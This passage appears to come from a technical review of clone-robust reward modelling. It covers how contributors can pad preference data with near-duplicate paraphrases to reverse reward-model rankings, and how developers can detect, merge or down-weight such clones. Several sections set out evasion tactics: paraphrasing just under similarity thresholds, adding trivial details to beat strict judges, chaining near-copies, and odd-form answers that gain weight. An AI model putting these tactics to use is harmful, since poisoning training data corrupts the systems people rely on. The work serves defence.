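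A ranked list shows which comparisons belong together, but many datasets store only pairs. Once someone has split a nine-response list into 36 separate records, a developer who doesn't know they came from the same list can't weight them as one prompt. Grouping records by prompt text would recover most lists, but a contributor could prevent this by changing a few words in each copy of the prompt.

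Records of which model wrote each response are most useful against accidental padding, since a dishonest contributor can attribute five paraphrases to five different models. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues published the scored responses as well as the final pairs, so outsiders can check what the selection left out. Publishing them also helps an attacker learn the selection rule, but that is of little use to an attacker who can't add responses.

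OpenAI limited each customer to 200 prompts to keep the range of uses broad, and the average customer in the reward model's training data contributed only about five. A similar limit of one response per contributor for each prompt would make padding harder, because submitting five versions of an answer would require five accounts. This limit would not stop someone who could open accounts freely, or a model that repeats itself.

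Another possible safeguard is to split the data by contributor, as OpenAI did when it put each customer's prompts either in the training data or in the data for checking the reward model. A customer's padding would then not appear in both. In the travel example, 70% of labelers prefer romance to art, so a reward model that padding had reversed would be right on only 30% of direct comparisons between the two in unpadded lists. Its accuracy across all ten pairs in those lists, however, would fall by only four percentage points. If travel made up 800 of 33,000 prompts, overall accuracy would fall by about a tenth of a point. A developer could therefore detect the reversal only by examining results by subject.

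The strongest of these procedures is to generate the candidates in-house, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT and the Apertus researchers did after discarding the public responses. This prevents a supplier or contributor from adding paraphrases, regardless of the labels. Insiders could still tamper with the data, and so could anyone who had corrupted one of the models that write the responses. Using many models reduces the influence of each, although Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers.

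None of this stops a trusted model from writing the same answer five times. A developer could ask for more samples than it needs and keep one of each distinct answer, but would first have to decide which responses count as the same.

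## Searching preference data for near-duplicates

A developer who wants to keep one version of each distinct answer first has to find the near-duplicates, which ordinary data cleaning is not designed to do. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, defines cleaning as finding wrongly labelled comparisons and removing or correcting them. If annotators compare a paraphrase with other responses honestly, those comparisons contain no such errors. Methods for finding redundant text come mostly from other work, such as removing repeated web pages from training data and detecting plagiarism.

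### Identical text and shared wording

The search that takes the least compute gives each text a short code, called a hash. Identical texts always have the same hash and different texts almost never do, so one pass through the data finds every exact copy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large collection of public preference pairs whose developers discarded a record only if its conversation, chosen response and rejected response all matched another record's. This check misses any copy that differs by even one character, so it misses every paraphrase.

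The same rule can distort the data when many annotators judge one pair. If 64 of 100 prefer $b$ to $c$, the rule keeps only one record in each direction, and the reward model learns that people are evenly split.

MinHash is a standard method for finding texts that share most of their wording. It breaks each text into overlapping sequences, such as every run of three words, and estimates how many of them two texts have in common. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of sequences, the measure is

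$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

To avoid comparing full sets, MinHash applies many hash functions to each text's sequences and keeps only the lowest value from each function. Two texts share any one of these lowest values with probability $J$, so the proportion they share is an estimate of $J$. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which cleans web text in many languages, keeps 112 values per text in 14 bands of eight. It compares two texts only if they match on a whole band, which happens with probability

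$$1 - (1 - J^8)^{14}$$

This probability is 92% when $J$ is 0.8 and 5% when $J$ is 0.5. The procedure then links every pair with an estimated $J$ of at least 0.8, treats all texts connected by links as one cluster, and keeps one text per cluster.

Searching preference data for near-duplicates takes little computing time. In *FindMyText*, Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026) indexed 171 million web pages by their word sequences in under two hours, using about 570 processor-hours. Preference datasets are usually hundreds of times smaller than this collection.

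MinHash flags many more duplicates than exact matching. On 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that exact matching flagged 5.8% as duplicates, while MinHash, using runs of three words and a similarity threshold of 0.9, flagged 31.3%. The rates for responses could be quite different, because people often reuse prompts with small edits.

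MinHash compares wording instead of meaning, so it can merge two answers that contradict each other and miss two that agree. Replacing one word in the middle of a 200-word response changes three of its 198 three-word runs, which leaves $J$ at 0.97 even if the new word reverses the advice. Replacing four well-spaced words with synonyms lowers $J$ below 0.9, and replacing every tenth word lowers it to about 0.54.

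### Shared meaning

Embeddings are better at catching reworded duplicates. The developer computes an embedding for each response, measures the similarity of each pair of embeddings (usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction), and groups responses whose embeddings are close together.

Olsen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that embedding search finds paraphrases. Their benchmark tests whether a method can find copied passages, so it counts a text as a false match if paraphrasing, reordering or inserted material has left no long passage intact. On Wikipedia articles, the embedding search almost always rated these rewritten texts as closer to the originals than the true matches were. It therefore failed completely at finding copied passages, but a search for paraphrases should rate rewrites as close. The test exaggerates the contrast,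 because the true matches were excerpts mixed with unrelated text.

A search can also match individual words by meaning. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) tested this by searching 10,000 web documents for the sources of sentences that GPT-5.4 had reworded. The share of sentences traced to the right document rose by 9.8 percentage points when the method allowed for inserted and deleted words and combined word similarities differently.

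The hard part of using embeddings is choosing a threshold. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers to the same prompt that used different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The median was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. *CommunityBench* (2026), which assembles sets of Reddit comments for people to choose between, rejects any candidate with a similarity of 0.8 or more to another. With the embeddings that Schaeffer and colleagues used, this rule would wrongly treat one or two of the six pairs in a typical set of four answers with different ideas as near-duplicates. *CommunityBench* uses a different embedding model, so the percentages may not carry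 over.

Different clustering algorithms also find different numbers of groups in the same answers. Jiang and colleagues described the answers to their prompt about time as two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three algorithms to 2,150 answers from the same project and got 4, 5 and more than 40 clusters. When a language model labelled the metaphors from the text alone, it found a river in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%. The rest used many rarer images. A developer could reasonably count 4 distinct answers to this prompt, or 40.

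Alternatively, a language model can read two responses and judge whether they say the same thing. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "Poland" and "the early Polish state", which share no words but mean the same in context. It found that a small judge's accuracy differed from a much larger one's by only 1.4% on average, but the small judge more often rejected unusual rewordings, so a search that used it would miss some paraphrases.

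Longer lists are harder to judge. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts and a language-model judge scored 100 lists of five answers based on how the answers grouped by meaning. The judge matched the experts' score exactly on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%. None of these tests used long, open-ended responses from preference data, where two answers can agree on the main point but differ in many details.

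A judge costs more than the other methods but is still affordable, because only responses to the same prompt need comparing. UltraFeedback has about 256,000 responses, four to a prompt, which makes 384,000 pairs. At Lambert's estimate of less than one cent per AI comparison, judging them all would cost under $4,000. A developer could spend less by sending the judge only the pairs whose embeddings pass a low similarity threshold.

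### What audits of public datasets report

No published audit appears to report what share of the responses in UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF are near-duplicates of another response to the same prompt. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's widely used set of human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The published figures measure related quantities.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) sorted about 76,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF and found 548, or 0.7%, in which the chosen and rejected responses were identical. Both responses in such a pair get the same score whatever the model learns, so the pair adds a constant to the loss and has no effect on training. In another 3%, GPT-4 chose each response twice in four attempts. Some of those may be paraphrases, but others are probably different answers of similar quality.

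Near-copies are apparently more common in HH-RLHF than in other datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compared the embeddings of winning and losing responses and found many more similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in a safety dataset, a set of Chatbot Arena votes or UltraFeedback. It shows the distributions of similarity but sets no threshold for near-copies, so it doesn't give a rate for them.

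However, similar pairs in HH-RLHF can hardly ever change the ranking of responses within a single prompt. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) reports 115,396 pairs for 115,092 prompts, so almost every prompt has only two responses and no third whose rank could change. UltraFeedback has 340,025 pairs for 63,591 prompts, or about five each, which leaves more room for redundant responses to affect rankings. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) says that the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt come from four models chosen at random from a pool of 17, which offers some protection.

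Combining datasets can also introduce duplicates. *When Data is the Algorithm* found that TuluDPO, a popular mixture, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, and removed the duplicates when using both. Joining the two without this step would give the shared records double weight.

The largest reduction was in a small dataset of reasoning problems. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) reports that removing repeated questions, and pairs whose two responses reached the same final answer, cut the dataset from 3,000 records to 1,659. Two solutions can reach the same answer by different reasoning, though, so the 45% removed were not all near-copies.

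Dataset publishers could make such audits easier by counting distinct responses as well as pairs. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) does this, reporting 2,357 different accepted responses and 5,329 different rejected ones in 5,386 pairs. Most accepted responses therefore appear in more than one pair. Using one response in several comparisons adds no new candidate, so this reuse is not padding, but a search that looked only for repeated text would flag it.

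### How far a paraphrase can drift

An attacker needs paraphrases that annotators treat like the original but that a search does not flag as near-duplicates. In the three-answer counterexample, $b$ does 0.19 better than $a$ against $c$ and has to make up a deficit of 0.09, so a single paraphrase of $c$ must preserve about 48% of that advantage. With two paraphrases, each must preserve 24%, and with four, 12%. Several loose paraphrases can therefore replace one close copy, provided they do not cluster with each other.

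An attacker can evade a search for shared wording with almost no effort by having a language model reword the responses. In the tests in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, rewording seldom appeared to change the meaning.

Embeddings are harder to evade because they respond to meaning, which is what the paraphrase has to preserve. If each embedding has length one, two texts with cosine similarity $s$ are this far apart:

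$$\sqrt{2(1-s)}$$

A paraphrase just below a similarity threshold of 0.8 is 0.63 away from the original. An answer with a different idea is typically about 0.77 away, based on the median that Schaeffer and colleagues measured. The paraphrase is thus about four-fifths as far away as an answer with a different idea, and at that distance the assumption that annotators value nearby texts almost equally implies very little about how they would value it. The attacker would have to test each loose paraphrase on real people. If a paraphrase kept only half of the original's advantage, confirming that advantage would take more than 200 comparisons with each of $a$ and $b$, instead of the 50 or 60 that are enough for $c$ itself.

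The developer can respond by lowering the threshold, but false matches increase quickly. At 0.7, more than half of the pairs with different ideas would count as duplicates.

An attacker could also get near-duplicates past a language-model judge. *FactCorrector* (2026) instructs its judge that "She bought a red car yesterday" and "She bought a car yesterday" are not equivalent, because the colour is a critical detail. This strictness is sensible for checking facts, but an attacker could exploit it by adding a small detail to each paraphrase that annotators will not care about. For example, two paraphrases of a travel answer would both stay in the data if they recommended bakeries on different streets.

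### Clusters without an attacker

A cluster of near-duplicates can form without anyone planting it, because language models often give similar answers to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per prompt from each of 42 models and found an average similarity of 0.82 between answers to the same prompt. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found average similarities of 0.86 between answers from the same model, 0.75 between answers from different models and 0.66 between answers from different people. A search with a similarity threshold of 0.8 would therefore flag a typical pair of answers from one model as duplicates.

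The time metaphors show how lopsided a candidate set can be even when no one has manipulated it. In a new sample of 750 answers from 15 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% mentioned a river. If a developer drew four answers at random from that pool, at least three would mention a river 83% of the time.

A better test is whether the data contain more repetition than their supposed source would produce. If the records name the model that wrote each response, the developer can sample that model again. Suppose it recommends food in 20% of new travel answers, but five of the nine responses in a stored list do so. That would happen by chance about 2% of the time. One such list is weak evidence, because a dataset with 10,000 prompts would contain about 200 of them by chance. The same excess on many prompts from one contributor would be hard to explain innocently.

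The location of near-duplicates can also help distinguish an attack from a model that repeats itself. An attacker has little reason to add near-duplicates to prompts on which annotators agree, whereas a repetitive model repeats itself on those too. Open-ended prompts tend to produce both disagreement and repetition, so developers should compare prompts of the same type. An attacker would also choose answers against which the target response does better than its rival, and these need not be the answers the model gives most often. A developer could therefore check whether the repeated answers consistently help one kind of response.

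Timing is a less reliable sign. A batch of similar responses added after someone has seen early results looks suspicious, but ordinary work can produce late additions too. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, 1.7% of prompts had unusually many responses because annotators had returned to them when different models were available. Hays and colleagues similarly note that near-identical leaderboard entries may just be successive versions of a model from one training run.

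These signs matter more for deciding whether to trust a supplier again than for the reward model, because accidental copies can reverse a ranking too.

### Merging what the search finds

In the counterexample, deleting the copy of $c$ and all its comparisons puts $a$ back in first place but discards honest votes. To keep those votes, the developer can pool the two versions of $c$ into one answer and weight each pair of distinct answers equally, however many votes it has. Then $a$ leads by 0.12, and the win rates against $c$ rest on twice as many votes as before. The equal weighting is necessary because the standard fit already gives identical responses the same score, so pooling alone leaves the fitted rewards unchanged, with $b$ ahead by 0.10.

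Pooling is particularly useful when each response appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping such responses into "meta-alternatives", each of which would have many comparisons. In the Paris experiment, all the descriptions of food could form one meta-alternative. However, the reward model could then no longer learn why visitors prefer one food description to another, at least from the pooled win rates.

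False merges do more harm than missed duplicates. Suppose two answers are identical except that one says two medicines are safe to take together and the other says they are unsafe. If the correct answer beats the other candidates 80% of the time and the wrong one beats them 10% of the time, pooling gives both a win rate of 45%. Keeping one at random is no better, because half the time it keeps the wrong one. An attacker who knew about the filter could use it against a rival by submitting a bad answer that differs from the rival's in one decisive word, so that the filter merges them. A judge with strict instructions is the best protection against false merges, although strictness also lets more paraphrases through.

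Merging identical responses handles exact clones, but Procaccia and colleagues state that no preprocessing can make the standard fit robust to approximate ones. They explain only briefly that the definition of robustness must hold for every tolerance $\delta$. Even a perfectly accurate search for near-duplicates would therefore not provide this robustness.

When responses are merged by a distance threshold, adding one near-copy can merge two different answers. Suppose two answers, $x$ and $y$, are exactly as far apart as the threshold, and the rule merges only responses closer than that. The rule keeps them separate. If someone adds a near-copy of $x$ that lies slightly towards $y$, it is within the threshold of both, so a method that joins linked responses puts all three in one cluster, and $x$ and $y$ then receive the same reward. Any step towards $y$, however small, has this effect. A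 developer could instead divide the space of answers into fixed regions and merge the responses within each region, but then a near-copy just across a border would count as a new answer.

This rules out a guarantee that holds for every candidate set. Merging may still work in most cases, since few sets happen to have two answers right at the threshold. The lack of a guarantee matters more when an attacker knows the threshold and can write text to fit it. Halpern and colleagues point out that methods that weight responses instead of removing them still require someone to specify when two responses count as close.

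A developer who generates the candidates can avoid some of these decisions. Zhang and colleagues recommend "negatively-correlated sampling", in which including one response makes a similar one less likely to be included. This reduces accidental repetition among the generated candidates but doesn't affect responses that someone adds later.

### Refitting the reward as an audit

A developer can test whether clusters of near-duplicates affected the reward by fitting it twice, once on the original data and once after collapsing each cluster into a single answer and weighting every pair equally. If the other answers to a prompt keep their order, the clusters did no visible harm on that prompt. Counting the clusters is a poor substitute for this comparison, which nobody appears to have published for a real preference dataset.

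The comparison between the two fits is more precise than either fit alone. In the padded counterexample, suppose annotators have cast 100 votes on each pair, counting the copy as a separate response. The gap between $a$ and $b$ has a standard error of about 0.14 in both fits, so neither $b$'s lead of 0.10 before collapsing nor $a$'s lead of 0.12 afterwards would be convincing. But both fits use the same votes, so most of the error cancels when the developer subtracts one gap from the other. The change of 0.22 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is strong evidence that the copy shifted the result, even though it is still uncertain which answer should rank first.

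For a neural network, the developer should repeat both fits with several random seeds, because training alone can reorder answers with similar scores. The developer should also try merging randomly chosen responses instead of the suspected duplicates, keeping the number and size of the groups the same. If random merging reorders the answers just as often, the clusters don't explain the reordering. The developer should also compare the two fits subject by subject.

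The comparison also needs to be repeated at different similarity thresholds. A paraphrase that the search misses stays in both fits and doesn't affect the comparison, so an unchanged ranking at 0.9 is only weak evidence against padding. If the ranking first changes at 0.7, where many different ideas merge, the cause could be hidden padding or false merges, and someone has to read the clusters to tell which. The developer can keep this manageable by reading only the clusters for prompts on which the top answer changed.

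## Weighting responses by the part of the answer space they represent

In the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues tried a weighted form of maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), the method used to fit reward models. The weighted MLE keeps every response and every vote and changes only how much each comparison counts. It therefore avoids the search for near-duplicates, which requires a yes-or-no decision about each pair of responses that a small change to the text can flip.

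### The definition and the weighted objective

The standard fit fails the test of robustness to approximate clones. In symbols, the test compares the rewards $r_Y$ learned from a candidate set $Y$ with the rewards $r_{Y'}$ learned after someone adds a response $y'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some $y$ in $Y$. For every $Y$ and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, some $\varepsilon > 0$ must ensure that

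$$|r_{Y'}(y) - r_{Y'}(y')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |r_{Y'}(z) - r_Y(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in Y$$

In this definition $\varepsilon$ can depend on the candidate set, so how close a copy must be may differ between prompts. Halpern and colleagues restate the definition with a single $\varepsilon$ for all candidate sets, which is a stronger requirement that the 2025 proof does not establish.

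The weighted MLE starts from an answer space $S$, a region of the embedding space that stands for all possible responses. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of $S$ that lies nearer to $y$ than to any other candidate, so the weights add up to one. Geometers call these nearest regions Voronoi cells. The fit then minimises

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,p(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y} w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

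Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large scores. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted version of the equation for the standard fit:

$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,p(y \succ z) = \lambda r(y) + \sum_{z} w(z)\,\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

The rewards therefore rank responses by their average win rate, with each opponent weighted by the size of its region. These weights depend only on where the responses lie, unlike Fleisig and colleagues' harmonic weights for leaderboards, which depend on a model's rank. If all the regions are the same size, the weighted and standard fits agree.

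Procaccia and colleagues also show that the weighted objective approximates a standard fit to every response in $S$, with each unseen response given the win rates of its nearest candidate. Using the weighted MLE therefore means choosing a mix of opponents spread evenly over the answer space instead of the mix in the data.

### Three responses on a line

Suppose the answer space is the interval from 0 to 1, and the counterexample's three responses lie at 0.2 ($a$), 0.5 ($b$) and 0.8 ($c$). The borders between their regions fall halfway between neighbours, at 0.35 and 0.65, so the weights are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Using the counterexample's win rates, the weighted averages are 0.525 for $a$, 0.500 for $b$ and 0.475 for $c$.

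| Added version of $c$ | Weight of $a$ | Weight of $b$ | Weight of $c$ | Weight of added version | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | – | $a$ |
| At 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.195 | $a$ |
| At 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.15 | $a$ and $b$ almost level |
| At 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | $b$ |

Adding a copy of $c$ at 0.81 splits the region that $c$ already had. The two versions still weigh 0.35 combined, so $a$ stays first, whereas in the standard fit one copy of $c$ puts $b$ first.

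A response at 0.65 takes 0.075 of weight from each neighbour. This is reasonable if it expresses a new idea, which should have some influence. But if it is a loose paraphrase that annotators value exactly as they value $c$, the versions of $c$ have a combined weight of 0.425, almost exactly the weight at which $b$ overtakes $a$. At 0.60, the paraphrase puts $b$ ahead, 0.514 to 0.506. An attacker can therefore still pad the data with paraphrases, but has to spread them out instead of clustering them.

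Such a paraphrase would have to lie closer to $b$ than to $c$ and still please the people who like $c$. Embeddings depend on style as well as meaning, so a version of $c$ in the wording and format of $b$ might meet both conditions.

### Why a near-copy changes little

The proof goes from the original fit to the padded one in three steps.

1. Keep the original responses but change their weights to those of the padded set, giving the original of the copied response the combined weight of both versions. A close copy barely moves the borders with other responses, so the weights, and therefore the rewards, change only slightly.
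2. Split that response into two identical ones and divide its weight between them. This changes no reward at all, because the weighted average win rates stay the same.
3. Replace the second version's borrowed win rates with its real ones. Annotators value nearby responses almost equally, so these rates differ only slightly, and the rewards again change only slightly.

Procaccia and colleagues bound the total change by a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so halving the bound requires a copy four times as close to the original. The multiple grows as the smallest weight shrinks. In the third step they use the smallest weight in the original set, but adding a copy can reduce the original response's weight far below that. In their example, three responses at the corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the last response is added a tenth of a side away, the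 copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls from 0.375 to 0.025.

The theorem survives, because a different argument does without the smallest weight. Consider the response whose reward rises most. Its lead over every other response can only grow, which raises each of the $\sigma$ terms in the equation above. The rise must therefore come from changes in the weights or the win rates. Let $s$ be the share of the answer space that passes from versions of one answer to versions of another, and $d$ the largest difference between a copy's win rate and its original's against the same opponent. Working through the three steps in this way shows that no reward changes by more than

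$$\frac{2(s + d)}{\lambda}$$

This bound does not depend on the number of copies. The published theorem covers one added response, but a thousand copies can do no more harm than one if they all stay very close to the original, because together they can take only a thin strip along the borders of its region. The bound is loose when the penalty is small. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it allows a transfer of 1% of the space to change a reward by 0.2, which is more than the gap between $a$ and $b$ in the standard fit.

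However, someone could add a chain of versions of $c$ at 0.79, 0.78 and so on down to 0.60, each a near-copy of the one before. The definition limits the effect of each addition but not their total effect, and after 20 additions $b$ is ahead.

### Honest labels and a fixed space

The definition compares datasets whose win rates equal those of the population, so it does not guarantee robustness to false labels. In the example on the line, with 100 votes on each pair, reversing four votes between $a$ and $b$ would put $b$ first under the weighted MLE, compared with five under the standard fit. A developer who adopts the weighted MLE still needs every defence against false labels.

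The weights also amplify random noise in the votes. Most real responses appear in only a few comparisons, and if one of them has a large region, those few votes count heavily. The standard fit would average them with many others.

The theorem also assumes that the answer space and the distances stay the same when the copy is added. This was not quite true in the Paris experiment, because Procaccia and colleagues applied principal component analysis to each dataset separately and used the unit cube in the resulting coordinates as their main answer space. Adding the "restaurants" descriptions changed the coordinate directions, which rotated the cube relative to the embeddings. A developer could avoid this by fixing the coordinates before collecting any responses.

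### Estimating weights in 1,500 dimensions

The weights are quick to calculate when the answer space is a line, but no practical method gives the exact regions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. For the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues therefore estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from the answer space and counting how many were nearest to each response.

For a single prompt with nine responses, 100,000 points is plenty, since a weight of one ninth would have a standard error of about 0.001. But each Paris dataset had 1,000 comparisons between freshly written descriptions, and so about 2,000 responses. Even if all the regions were equal, each response would get only about 50 points, for an error of about 14% in its weight and 20% in the product of two weights. The experiment would have needed 200,000 points to match the 100 per region used in *High-Dimensional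 Uncertainty Quantification via Tensor Regression with Rank Determination and Adaptive Sampling* (2021), which estimates the same kind of region for a different purpose.

The shape of the space causes a larger problem. A random point in a unit cube with 1,500 dimensions is typically about 22 units from the origin, which is one corner of the cube. The embeddings have length one and principal component analysis centres them on the origin, so all the responses lie within about one unit of it and are almost equally far from the random point. Every coordinate of the random point is positive, so which response is nearest depends largely on the sum of that response's coordinates. That sum is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of a principal component changes it but describes the data equally well.

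A rough calculation that treats the coordinates as normally distributed suggests that only about a tenth of the 2,000 responses would be nearest to any of the 100,000 points, and the rest would get no weight. A comparison counts only if both of its responses have some weight, so perhaps ten of the 1,000 comparisons would affect the fit. A cube of the same size centred on the responses would spread the weights much more evenly.

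If Procaccia and colleagues used the cube as they describe it, the weighted rewards may have stayed the same on both Paris datasets partly because the network had so little to learn from. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the weighted MLE works on text, although the theorem does not depend on the experiment. They acknowledge that the cube may include many points that correspond to no reasonable answer, so they also tried a space closer to the observed responses.

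*Voronoi Density Estimator for High-Dimensional Data* (2022) measures the regions another way. It draws random directions from each point, finds how far the region extends along each one and adds up the results. This guarantees every region a positive estimate. In 1,500 dimensions, however, a region that extends 1% further in every direction has about three million times the volume, so a few unusually long directions can determine the whole estimate. The method can limit this by using a function that fades with distance, but that amounts to choosing a different answer space.

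A developer could instead reduce the embeddings to a few dozen dimensions before calculating the weights. This would make the regions easier to measure, but responses that differ only in the discarded dimensions would count as copies.

### Isolated responses

A response gets more weight when it is farther from other responses, whether or not anyone would want such an answer. Suppose that three ordinary answers lie at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the line and a strange one, perhaps a poem, lies at 0.9. Their weights are 0.15, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.40, respectively. The poem has the most influence, and the answer at 0.3 comes second because it is next to the large gap between the ordinary answers and the poem.

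A large weight does not raise a response's own reward. It makes the other responses' results against it count for more. Like a decoy that loses to every response, a poem that everyone rejects does little harm, apart from the weight it takes from its neighbour. The risk comes from odd responses that some candidates beat more often than others. The target's lead over the rival in weighted average win rate is

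$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,\big[\,p(t \succ z) - p(r \succ z)\,\big]$$

One version of a well-chosen answer in an unusual form might increase this sum more than a dozen close copies would. The attacker could translate the answer, present it as a dialogue or pad it with irrelevant detail, as long as annotators still judge it the same way as the original.

Models also sometimes produce odd responses by accident, such as answers in the wrong language or answers that break off after a few words. These tend to lie far from the other responses, so the weighted MLE would give them more influence than a standard fit does. Developers would therefore need to filter them out first. But a filter that removed everything unusual would also remove rare, sensible answers, whose influence the weights are meant to protect.

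### Weights based on balls of a fixed size

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies the weighting problem on its own. Its main application is benchmarks that combine many tests into one score, where a skill measured by several similar tests can be counted repeatedly. The mathematics is not specific to tests, so a developer could use the paper's weights in the objective above.

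They begin with five requirements, or axioms:

- Every item gets a positive weight.
- Items that the distances cannot tell apart get equal weights.
- Two items that are close enough get nearly equal weights.
- Moving every item slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of an item barely changes the weights of items beyond a set distance from it.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer considered a stronger version of the last requirement, under which a cluster of near-copies would keep the same total weight however many it contained, but this conflicts with treating near-copies equally. Suppose one item stands alone and three near-copies lie together far away, so that each group should get half the weight. If the three form an equilateral triangle, each gets a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, the pair should count as one item, so the third gets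 a quarter and each of the pair an eighth. These weights stay unequal even if the whole cluster shrinks until all three are almost identical. They chose equal treatment and gave up the fixed total.

Their construction draws a ball of radius $r$ around each item. Every point in a ball carries the same amount of weight, divided equally among the items whose balls contain it. If $B$ is the union of all the balls and $N(u)$ is the number of items within $r$ of the point $u$, the weight of $y$ is

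$$g_r(y) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(B)} \int_{B_r(y)} \frac{1}{N(u)}\,du$$

These weights provably meet all five requirements in ordinary Euclidean space. On the line, with a radius of 0.05, they compare with nearest-region weights as follows.

| Positions of the responses | Nearest-region weights | Ball weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.81 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.155, 0.195 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.18, 0.18 |
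| 0.2, 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 | 0.35, 0.225, 0.15, 0.275 | 0.25 each |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.25 each |

Ball weights solve the problem of isolated responses, because no item can count for more than one full ball. With $n$ items, each gets a weight of at least $1/n^2$, whereas a nearest-region weight can be arbitrarily small. Ball weights also do not require choosing an outer boundary for the answer space, a choice that Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticise as arbitrary in the nearest-region method.

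They also object that nearest-region weights treat near-copies very unequally, as in the square, where the copy got 16 times the weight of its original. This often does no harm to a reward model, because only the combined weight of equally valued copies affects the other responses. It matters when the copies have different voting records. If the copy has only a few votes, or false ones, the fit depends almost entirely on those votes rather than on the original's larger set of honest ones. An attacker who can plant false votes on one new response could exploit this.

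#### The price of equal treatment

Berriaud and Wattenhofer gave up the fixed total that keeps a reward ranking stable. When balls around different answers overlap, each added copy of one answer takes more of the overlap from the other. With a radius of 0.25 and the three responses at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the weights are 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36. Adding one exact copy of $c$ raises the combined weight of its versions to 0.39, and adding five raises it to 0.43, which is enough to rank $b$ first. At this radius, a fit with ball weights would not be robust to approximate clones.

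A radius small enough that different answers don't overlap avoids this but gives less protection against loose paraphrases. With a radius of 0.05, a version of $c$ at 0.65 counts as a completely new answer. The versions of $c$ then have half the weight and $b$ wins easily. A radius of 0.15 happens to protect against both the exact copies and the version at 0.65, but not against one at 0.60. Berriaud and Wattenhofer also allow averaging over a range of radii, which makes the result depend less on a single choice, but someone still has to choose the range.

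In many dimensions, the radius must be much larger than the distances between similar responses for their balls to overlap substantially. Two balls in 1,500 dimensions share only a third of their volume when their centres are 5% of a radius apart. For paraphrases at a distance of 0.3 to share that much, the radius would have to be about 6, which is six times the length of the embeddings. Responses 0.77 apart, the typical distance between answers with different ideas, would then share about 1%. A suitable radius can therefore exist, but a developer who based it on typical distances between responses would get almost no sharing. The formal guarantee of nearly equal treatment requires responses to be even closer together, within a 600,000th of the radius, to ensure that their weights differ by at most 0.01.

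Ball weights are easier to estimate. The algorithm draws random points inside each ball and counts how many other balls contain them, so no points fall in empty regions and the number of points needed does not depend on the dimension. That number grows with the square of the number of responses. For nine responses, the theorem guarantees errors below 0.01 with 95% confidence after about 2.3 million points per response. This figure is conservative, but the method still suits lists of responses to one prompt better than a pool of thousands.

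### Deciding which responses count as close

Both kinds of weight take the distances as given. As Halpern and colleagues warn, this replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of specifying when responses count as close. The guarantee holds only for the chosen embedding and distance measure and, with nearest-region weights, the chosen answer space.

Different embeddings could reasonably group the same responses differently. One that is sensitive to length and format would place a short and a long answer with the same advice far apart, so they would count as two. One that is sensitive mainly to subject matter would place advice for and against a medicine close together. No embedding is right for every prompt, because the differences that matter to annotators depend on the question. For example, the language of an answer hardly matters when the prompt asks for a sum, but matters a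 great deal when it asks for a translation.

A wrong judgement of closeness does less damage in weighting than in deduplication. If the two answers that disagree about combining medicines lie close together, each still keeps its own votes and score, and the error affects only how much each one counts as an opponent.

An attacker who knows the embedding can still measure each paraphrase's weight before submitting it and keep the ones that spread out most. A developer could make this harder by keeping the embedding private, and could calculate the weights with several embeddings to see whether the top answer changes. If it does, the votes alone are not enough to determine which answer should come first, and someone has to read the responses and decide which differences matter.

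## Learning a distribution over answers instead of a reward

The weighted MLE still gives each response a score, and its protection against redundant responses depends on how an embedding measures closeness. Another approach uses the win rate for every pair of responses, instead of scores, to decide how often the model should give each answer. Adding exact copies of a response then makes no difference, and the approach doesn't need an embedding.

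### A game between two answers

Imagine two players who each name a response to the same prompt without seeing the other's choice. A randomly chosen annotator picks the response they prefer, and the player who named it wins. On average, a player who names $y$ against $z$ gains the majority margin:

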